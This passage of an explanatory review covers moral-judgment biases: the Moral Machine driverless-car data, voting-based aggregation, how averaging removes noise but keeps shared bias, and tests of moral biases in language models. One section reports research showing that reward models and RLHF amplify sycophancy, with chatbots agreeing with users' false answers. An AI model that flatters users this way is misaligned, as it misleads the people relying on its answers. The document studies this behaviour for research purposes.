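The reply included unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after a session, could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter. The midpoint meant that it should not matter at all. Visitors continued to favour humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers and staying on course. Status was the only attribute for which the slider positions clearly differed from visitors' earlier choices. Those choices had favoured high-status characters, but on the slider visitors mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concluded that the choices may reflect an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car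 acted on it.

Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. This makes the result for age less convincing but strengthens the result for status, because visitors had to move the status slider away from its starting point to produce that result.

### Impartial rules, viewpoints and realistic driving

Telling a driverless car to treat a man and a woman equally doesn't determine which of them it should hit when it must hit one. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced "treat equally" with three specific rules that ignore who the people are: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of 102 participants judged all three rules in dilemmas about gender, status and age.

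Overall, people chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it in 90% of cases for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the Moral Machine slider data. Many people want a car to spare a child rather than an old person, even when they can choose the impartial option.

Staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, at 76%, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating. Paulo and colleagues suggest that it appeals because under it nobody deliberately decides to kill. If so, some of the support may come from omission bias rather than a wish to be impartial.

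In several experiments, the action people wanted the car to take also depended on whose position they imagined themselves in. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* investigates perspective, among other influences, in seven studies with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. The influence of perspective may not be a bias in the sense of an error, since someone who imagines being the passenger may simply want to survive. Visitors to the Moral Machine see the accident from outside and are not told what relationship they have to the victims.

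A more basic objection is that real cars do not face such choices. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues argue that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use, and that engineers and policymakers should not rely on them. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing cars on common sense instead. Awad and colleagues accept that their scenarios are technologically unrealistic, because the car always knows exactly who is in front of it and who will die. They reply that we should agree on principles beforehand, however rare the cases are, and that cars will also have to divide smaller risks among road users.

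This defence gives a good reason to study how people want cars to distribute risk, but a weaker reason to apply their answers about deaths that are certain. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of research on driverless cars, people's preferences differ depending on whether the probabilities are known. It also describes a study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this produced the best result. The Moral Machine never offers that option, because the car's brakes have failed.

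### Value, heuristic or product of the task

The preference for sparing more people looks the most like a value. It remained when people could choose equal treatment instead, and they can apply it without considering who the victims are. It has limits, since most people refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five.

The preference for the young is harder to classify. People can justify it by saying that a child has more years to lose, and many stand by it when they have an alternative. It may also come partly from the rule that one must protect children. That rule is sound partly because children are less able to protect themselves, but an old man is as helpless as a child in front of a car without brakes. An ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Its members and the majority of visitors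 therefore disagree about a value, and neither side has an obvious standard for showing that the other is mistaken.

The preference for saving people of higher status is the most likely of the five to be an error. Visitors rejected it when they set the sliders, so it counts as an error by Pizarro and Uhlmann's standard. Few moral theories support it either. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which scored 51,122 visitors by how often they followed the principles of several ethical theories, left out status, gender and fitness because those theories do not distinguish between people on those grounds. Visitors may have answered an easier question, such as which person they admire more, instead of whom the car should save. Nobody has shown that the high-status person still seems more worth saving to people who reject the preference, so there is no evidence yet that the preference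 is a moral illusion.

Visitors may have spared people crossing legally because those who break a rule have brought the danger on themselves. This principle is reasonable for deciding who should pay for a dented car, but it becomes a misfiring heuristic if people apply it without asking whether death is a fitting penalty for jaywalking. Someone who has asked that question may still think that a careful pedestrian should not die because another was careless. The preference persisted on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's second experiment, so the forced choice did not create it.

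The preference for staying on course depends more on the task than the other preferences do. It had the smallest effect of the nine in the Moral Machine, although omission bias appears in many other experiments. The website may have weakened it by presenting both outcomes as equally available and by having a car make the decision. When Paulo and colleagues offered staying on course as a rule for ignoring personal differences, it was the most popular choice. A reluctance to swerve could be a heuristic in either case, but these data do not show how strong it is.

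### Turning the choices into votes

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. Some of its creators then joined computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to use the data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued that when people can't agree on the correct ethical principles, a machine can use society's opinions instead. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.

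The first stage produces a model of each voter. A list of numbers, x, describes each outcome by features such as how many people die, their ages and whether they are pedestrians. The voter has a matching list of weights, β, which says how much each feature counts for or against an outcome. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives an example of two people with opposite weights on pedestrians' lives who both give a negative weight to the number of deaths. The model predicts the voter's choice between outcomes a and b by

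P(voter prefers a to b) = Φ(β · (x_a − x_b))

where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability, using the bell curve. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The software picks the weights that best fit the voter's recorded choices.

In the second stage, the system averages everyone's weights into a single model of society. In the third, when a car faces a dilemma, the system uses this model to work out how the population would vote, then applies a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters here. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest average score. The car can therefore compare average scores without working out the votes.

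They quote an earlier paper in which Vincent Conitzer and others suggest that such a system could be morally better than any individual because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". The following invented example shows which mistakes disappear.

| Weight in favour of sparing | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional person | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
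| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Someone of higher status | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging the voters' preferences cancels out their disagreements about pedestrians. They all lean towards people of higher status, so the average does too, however many voters there are.

The last stage strengthens the shared leaning. If the car must hit either an executive or a homeless person and nothing else differs, the average model predicts that people would spare the executive about 66% of the time, since Φ(0.4) is 0.66. The car would spare the executive every time, even if the average weight were only 0.01, because it always chooses the option with the higher score.

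The model also treats how many people agree as a measure of how strongly they feel. If developers trained it on forced choices in which 87.7% of people saved a woman over a man, it would need a weight of about 1.16 on gender to reproduce those choices, which is more than the weight on an additional life in the table. Yet 97.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted men and women treated equally when they had that option. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a similar inference in a system for allocating donated kidneys. They point out that preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

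A heuristic that visitors share therefore enters the system when they choose between two pictures, and the later stages have no information that could distinguish it from a value. Noothigattu and colleagues included one safeguard by holding the vote only if the car has no technical way out and the law does not dictate what to do. So a law like the German rule against considering personal features would stop the car from acting on status or age, but lawmakers would have to know which preferences to exclude.

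### Reanalyses in 2025 and 2026

Awad and colleagues estimated one effect for each attribute, which assumes the software combined attributes at random. *ConjointNet* (2025), which reanalyses about 15.2 million choices between groups of pedestrians, reports that the website did not fully randomise the attributes. It adds a non-linear component to the usual model so that it can represent preferences that depend on a combination of attributes, such as wanting to spare children only if they are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues had checked their estimates against the proportions of characters that visitors actually saw and found little difference, so the incomplete randomisation probably matters more for predicting individual choices than for the direction of the main effects.

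Newer work on automated voting also selects and groups the visitors differently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. This makes the model of each person more reliable, but those who remain are unusually keen on the task, since the average visitor made about 17 decisions.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter with 24 weights. A country approves of a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. Counting each country once prevents those with many visitors to the Moral Machine website from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't correct a bias that most countries share, because a policy that copies the bias gains their approval.

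Researchers also use the results as a standard for judging other machines. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares language models' answers with the human results, and *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses national scores to audit robots in dilemmas where nobody dies. In the second paper, the preference for saving more people is 0.68 in the United States, 0.53 in Mexico, 0.21 in China and 0.00 in Japan. The scale sets the weakest preference among 117 countries to zero and the strongest to one, so Japan's score means that its visitors had the weakest preference, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. In Awad and colleagues' chart of the original effects, most countries lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. An auditor who read the zero literally would expect a robot in Japan to ignore how many people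 it could help.

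## Why averaging many judgments removes noise but keeps shared bias

A system built on many people's choices would remove some, but not all, of the individual moral mistakes that Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues hoped it would. A simple statistical model separates the mistakes that disappear in an average from those that remain.

### A model of error in judgment

Suppose judges rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 100, and some benchmark gives the correct rating. We can write each rating as a sum:

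judgment = benchmark value + shared bias + individual noise

Shared bias is an error in the same direction across most judges, such as one caused by a question's wording. For simplicity, every judge in the model has the same bias, b. Noise is scatter between different judges' judgments, or between one judge's judgments over time. It averages zero across all possible judges, because any part that didn't would count as bias. Its standard deviation is σ.

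Now average the ratings of n judges. The average of n copies of b is still b, so the bias stays the same size. The noise partly cancels, because some judges err upwards and others downwards. If the judges err independently, the variance of the average noise is σ² ÷ n. To find the typical error, square the sum of the bias and the average noise, which gives b², plus the squared noise, plus a cross term. The cross term averages zero because the noise does. Taking the square root returns the result to the original scale:

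expected error = √(b² + σ² ÷ n)

With a bias of 8 points and a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives these results.

| Number of judges | Error from noise alone | Total expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

Averaging the first hundred judgments removes most of the error, and adding another 9,900 removes about a quarter of a point more. A researcher with 10,000 ratings could estimate the average judgment to within 0.4 points with 95% confidence, even though that average is eight points from the correct answer.

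The average rating estimates only the sum of the benchmark and the bias. An average of 68 could come from a benchmark of 60 and a bias of 8, or from a benchmark of 68 and no bias, and more ratings of the same kind would not help us tell which. A value model trained on the ratings would predict 68 in either case.

### Majority labels and small biases

Developers often reduce several people's choices to a single label, the answer most of them chose. This can turn a small bias into a large one. If a question would otherwise divide people evenly, but its wording moves the split to 55% against 45%, the label records only the answer the wording favored.

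| Number of judges | Chance that the favoured answer wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Among 101 judges, the favoured answer gets about 56 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. It needs 51 to win, so it loses only when its vote falls at least one standard deviation below its average. Among 1,001 judges, it loses only when its vote falls more than three standard deviations below its average.

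McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate for wording effects, d = 0.22, is equivalent to a gap between 55% under one wording and 45% under its opposite. If two panels of 1,001 people read opposite wordings, their majority votes would therefore almost always produce opposite labels, and neither label would show how close the vote was.

Recording the percentages avoids this problem, but later training can still magnify the bias. A reward model, which learns to score a chatbot's answers, represents how often people prefer one answer to another as the difference between the two scores. If people prefer an answer 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.20. Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

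Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training. It multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to the power of β times the score difference, where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If β is 10, a score difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to choose each of two answers half the time would choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

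Their experiments tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, using factual questions with clear correct answers. For each question containing a user's false answer, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

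When the researchers generated several new replies to each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common as the number of candidates grew. On the other questions, it became less common. Selecting for high scores therefore strengthened whichever leaning the reward model already had. Shapira and colleagues attribute the leaning toward agreement to the people who supplied the preferences. Earlier research found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views, but this experiment measured only the reward models.

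### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In 1785 he considered a group voting on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and votes independently of the others, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

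The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. The same mathematics applies to the majority labels above. If each label is more likely than not to match the answer the wording favours, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to match it too.

Voters are rarely independent, even when they vote in secret and never speak to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they often see the same evidence, think in the same concepts or sit in the same hot room, and each of these common causes can mislead many voters at once. A better version of the theorem assumes that voters are independent only once these circumstances are taken into account, and allows for some circumstances in which most voters go wrong. Larger groups still do better on average, but their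 chance of being right approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, which is usually less than 100%.

For example, suppose one case in five is misleading, and each voter is right 30% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the rest. Overall, a single voter is right 62% of the time. If voters' errors were independent, a majority of 101 voters would be right more than 99% of the time. But because the same cases tend to mislead every voter, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding voters does not help.

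Moral heuristics produce shared bias because the feature of a case that misleads one person tends to mislead others too. As more people vote, the majority follows a shared heuristic more consistently, including in cases where it gives the wrong answer.

The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement is controversial for moral questions, but that meeting it does not take moral facts independent of human beings. Standards that a society had settled before the vote would be enough. If "right" meant whatever most people judge to be right, a shared bias would be impossible, and a large enough poll could never be wrong. Few people seem to regard their own verdicts this way. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine spared high-status characters, then mostly asked for status not to count.

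### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Developers often check the quality of labels by measuring how much the annotators who supplied them agree. This measures noise but not shared bias. If everyone's rating rises by eight points, the differences between ratings stay the same, and so does any measure of agreement based on those differences.

In the voting example, two voters chosen at random give the same answer 58% of the time, whether the case is ordinary or misleading, so no one could tell from the rate of agreement alone which cases were misleading.

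A strong shared bias can increase agreement. Since 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students made the error about Linda, two students chosen at random would have agreed about three times in four, nearly always on the wrong answer. Likewise, the near-perfect correlations between different groups' punishment ratings in the jury studies show that the groups ranked the cases in nearly the same order, but don't show whether that order was correct.

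### How much moral judgments change from week to week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured the noise in people's judgments by having 288 people, mostly in Britain, rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, killing one person would save others, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether someone should do it. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise, but kept each person's dilemmas in the same order, so a change of order cannot explain the results.

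About half the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points. In 14% of cases, people switched from thinking the act should be done to thinking it should not, or the reverse. They switched most often (20%) in a case about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, which resembles the trolley switch. The rate was only 10% for the footbridge push and 8% for a surgeon who could kill one patient to supply organs for five. Ratings of the push also barely changed in the experiments on order.

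People may change their minds for good reasons, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third session. People who had switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again, which suggests wavering more than a considered change of mind. People who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. Some of the switching may have come from participants who did not take the task seriously.

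The ratings in the first two sessions correlated at 0.66 on average. If ratings are equally spread out in both sessions, about two-thirds of their variance comes from lasting differences between people and one-third from temporary changes. If we divide the noise in the earlier model in these proportions, developers who can collect only ten ratings can expect an error of 10.2 from asking ten judges once each and 18.5 from asking one judge ten times. Asking one judge repeatedly removes only the temporary changes, while averaging across judges also removes lasting differences, some of which may be real disagreements about values in which one side is right.

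Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested a kind of question researchers use to gather preferences for AI systems. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given facts such as how many years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled.

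When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals stuck to the same answer about 99% of the time. On the three pairs that divided people in the larger of the two studies, participants went against their own usual choice 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. The smaller study, with 19 people, found similar but weaker results. Both samples came mainly from the United States.

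People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose either without contradiction. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones on the divisive pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models trained on different sessions of answers from a perfectly consistent artificial judge agreed on 89%, so some of the disagreement between models comes from the small amount of training data and not from changes in people.

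Averaging does not completely remove this noise when people choose between two options. In one of the divisive pairs, 72% of choices favoured one patient, and people departed from their usual choice 12% of the time. If everyone departed equally often, about 79% of people would have that patient as their settled choice. The majority favours the same patient either way, but a model that uses the 72% to measure how strongly people feel would underestimate the strength of their feeling.

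In another pair, the patient who came out ahead received only 52.9% of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues say that instability makes it hard to be certain people prefer this patient. More participants would settle whether the small majority is real, but not whether it reflects a preference or a bias of a few points. In a case this close, such a bias would decide the label, so a shared bias is most likely to determine the majority on questions where people waver.

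### Where the effects arise

The effects covered so far can be sorted by what causes them.

| Source of the effect | Example | Result of averaging many judges |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's passing state | Tiredness, or a smell in the room | It averages out if the judges' states are unrelated |
| The order of the cases | Judging the push before the switch | It averages out if each judge sees a random order, with the exception described below |
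| The wording of the question | "Save five" or "kill one" | It stays in the labels if everyone reads the same wording |
| The case itself | A safety device that can kill | It stays in the labels under any wording or order |

Passing states do not average out if the judges share them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who compare chatbots' answers while under lasting strain, for example from exposure to accounts of abuse at work. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the chance of preferring one kind of answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. For illustration, if strain affects 20% of the labels and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, however many annotators there are. Nobody has shown that strain changes these annotators' preferences, and most of the evidence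 about their working conditions comes from related jobs such as content moderation.

Annotators who work for the same company may also make similar errors because they share training, schedules and instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the answers of people in the same group is 0.1, their answers are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. In the earlier model, the noise in the average would be 2.9 points instead of 0.6. Hiring from more groups could reduce it further, but hiring more people into the same five groups could never reduce it below 2.8, because each group's shared error would remain.

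A bias that only one group shares affects the average in proportion to that group's share of the judges. If 70% of judges belong to a group with a bias of 10 points and the rest have none, the average is off by 7 points, and recruiting more judges in the same proportions does not change that. Visitors to the Moral Machine website in Latin America favoured high-status characters more than visitors in East Asia did, so the size of this preference in the pooled data depends partly on how many visitors came from each country.

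Randomising the order of cases stops any one sequence from affecting everybody, but it does not recover the ratings people would give each case on its own. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so a random order would give about 3.7. Ratings of the push case barely changed, so they do not offset this shift. Nobody knows which of these three figures for the switch case is most accurate.

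The effect of a question's wording stays in the labels because developers usually show every annotator the same question. An experimenter can at least detect this effect by rewording the question, as Petrinovich and O'Neill did, and seeing whether the answers change.

An effect that comes from the case itself is much harder to tell apart from a value. People who choose the more dangerous airbag because the safer one might kill them are reacting to something in the choice, and they would react the same way on another day, in another order or under another description. A sound moral conviction would produce the same pattern. Koehler and Gershoff came closest to isolating the reaction by removing the betrayal from the choice. Their comparison shows that the betrayal changed people's choices, but it can't establish whether the betrayal should have changed them.

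## Tests of moral biases in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune this base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Human moral errors could enter at either stage, and training could also create errors that people don't make.

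Models are easier to test than people in one respect. An experimenter can give a model each version of a dilemma in a separate conversation, so the first answer cannot influence the second.

### More reluctant to act than people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a person would. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. All four date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

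Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the common good. The models' answers to these were more altruistic than people's. The other 13 set a moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. They favored inaction whether or not acting would break a rule, so a strict attachment to rules can't explain the difference.

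In a preregistered second study with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again preferred inaction, and most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show the bias towards "no", though the wording influenced them a little. The standard for calling this reversal an error is as firm as in the disease problem, since nobody can sensibly advise both against doing something and against not doing it.

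A third study, also preregistered, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example towards a roommate. The models showed both biases again, but Dolan reports that the 491 human participants showed neither. So the models' bias towards inaction does not depend on life-and-death cases.

The fourth study compared the base version of Llama 3.1, the chatbot version, and Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

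### Inaction or the word "no"

A test for omission bias has to vary the result of inaction between versions of a case. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and the model must decide whether the driver should. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects, and the model must decide whether the driver should object. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it be killed humanely in the second.

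The table gives results for some of the 13 models they tested. The first row shows what random answers would produce.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
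| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The two smallest models in the table favoured the same outcome in both versions less often than expected by chance. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model was less biased. GPT-4o, one of the models in Cheung's study, hardly favoured inaction here, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the dilemmas and the prompt.

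These rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary cases. The researchers had a model answer several hundred difficult scenarios from the standpoint of five ethical theories, and kept only those on which the theories disagreed. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models did worse than people would.

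Prompts that asked for more thought had mixed effects on these eight models. Telling them to think step by step reduced how often they chose inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but increased how often they chose action in both from 6% to 14%. Telling them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased how often they chose inaction in both versions to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models were rationalising a hasty first answer.

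In this test, the inaction option is always "no", so a model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a way to separate such causes. He gave 20 established dilemmas, some of them from Cheung's study, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026, and collected about 1.35 million answers. He asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. He also reversed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. Comparing the combinations shows whether a model favors a word, a position in the order or a kind of verdict. He measured each bias on a scale from −1 to 1.

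Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 on the ordinary yes-or-no questions. On average, it said it approved at most 9% of the time, yet said it was not opposed at least 91% of the time. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the score, and its position on the page for −0.21. When letters replaced the words, the model had no clear preference for either verdict. Huang could decode only some of this model's answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

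GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, looked almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions (−0.08), a score that would have placed it among the best models in the study. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, leaning towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed, with a pull of 0.42.

Every configuration Huang tested had at least one such bias, and newer models were not consistently less biased. Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases, but Huang warns that this may not mean it is robust. A model's bias appears mainly on dilemmas where it is nearly undecided, and Opus 5 was so decisive that few dilemmas could reveal a bias.

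The bias seems to come largely from the answer format. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to a course of action. Two other models classified these replies and agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated well with the models' ratings on graded scales (typically 0.87). Huang did not compare the models with people, and the dilemmas are familiar enough that they may have been in the models' training data.

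### Other effects of order and wording

In a 2019 experiment, people judged the morality and competence of someone who used statistics about men and women to make a guess about a person. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* describes the same experiment repeated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Whether the man or the woman came first had no significant effect on people's answers, accounting for only 0.2% of the variation. It accounted for about 12% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 27% in GPT-4o's.

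This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from different people, so a shift of the same size accounts for more of the variation in the model's answers. But the effect on people was too small for this to explain the whole difference.

To tell whether the order of the options changes a model's verdicts, an experimenter also has to ask the same question twice without changing anything. According to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order changed one model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's human participants switched sides in 14% of cases when they saw the same dilemmas in the same order a week later.

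Some newer tests have no human comparison. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' answers to moral questions often depended on whether the question asked if someone should or should not do something, and recommended studying how people respond to the same change. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on allocating medical resources between two patients. Describing a patient's race in moralised language shifted all four models' choices more than a neutral description did. But moralised language also signals the speaker's opinion, so the two descriptions are not equivalent.

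Cheung's results suggest that wording affects models more than people, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says the general question "remains unsettled".

### Moral Machine dilemmas

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 driverless-car dilemmas modelled on those of the Moral Machine website. The models broadly agreed with the site's human visitors in sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but the models' preferences were often stronger. Takemoto suggested that models may be more uncompromising than people.

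Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test with the smallest Llama 2 chatbot, released in 2023, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They got nearly identical results with Takemoto's original prompt and 50,000 dilemmas. When they changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Swapping the two original labels also changed the results substantially.

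They also found that Takemoto's software had distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels. Suppose a model always picks Case 1, and Case 1 spares the young in 60% of the dilemmas about age. The model will spare the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, which looks like a preference of 0.20 for the young, although age has no effect on its choices. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, some models chose more or less at random on several attributes.

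Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This is convincing for Llama 2 and for any study that used a single prompt, but less clearly right for later models, since Huang found that some of them give the same answer across many forms of a question. In simpler cases without a moral conflict, the models Oh and Demberg tested answered accurately whatever the prompt.

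The way answers are sampled may also explain part of why language models seem more uncompromising than people. Oh and Demberg, following Takemoto, ran Llama 2 at a "temperature" of 0.6, a setting that makes likely answers more likely by raising the odds of one answer over another to the power of 1 ÷ 0.6. Moral Machine visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time, which are odds of about 2.9 to 1. A model that had learned exactly those odds for every such dilemma would spare the young about 86% of the time at this setting, so its measured preference would be 0.71, compared with the visitors' 0.49.

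Later studies test more models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers versions of GPT from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and o1, all now superseded. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far each model's preferences on the nine attributes are from the human average. A model that shared visitors' preference for high-status characters would therefore score better than one that ignored status, although visitors mostly disowned that preference afterwards.

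Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine language models on dilemmas about people with different protected attributes. They found biases in every model, and the open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups. These results are hard to compare directly with the Moral Machine's because the dilemmas differ.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet answered exactly the same questions as people had. This makes the comparison direct but leaves in any bias towards the first option or a particular label, which the researchers checked for separately. Balancing the labels and positions removes these biases, but the models then no longer answer the same questionnaire as the people did.

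### Errors that models share with people

The clearest example of a bias shared by people and language models is the blame bias against driverless cars reported in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Chu's team point out that models may learn the values and biases in the human writing they are trained on. Whether this bias is an error depends on the comparison. If a driverless car and a human driver cause the same accident in the same way, blaming the car more seems arbitrary. But the car's manufacturer had years to prepare for the situation, while the driver had perhaps a second, and this may justify holding the manufacturer to a higher standard.

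*A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5, both long since superseded, were like people in being more willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal trolley cases, such as the switch, than in personal ones, such as the footbridge push. It remains disputed whether this pattern is an error in people.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied a nonmoral bias, loss aversion, which is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Models displayed it even when the text they were given called it a bias. When the prompt included a detailed scientific report, the amount of loss aversion in the report predicted the amount in the model's answers. If training works similarly, articles that warn about omission bias could teach a model to have it. But this experiment varied the prompt, which may influence a model differently from training text.

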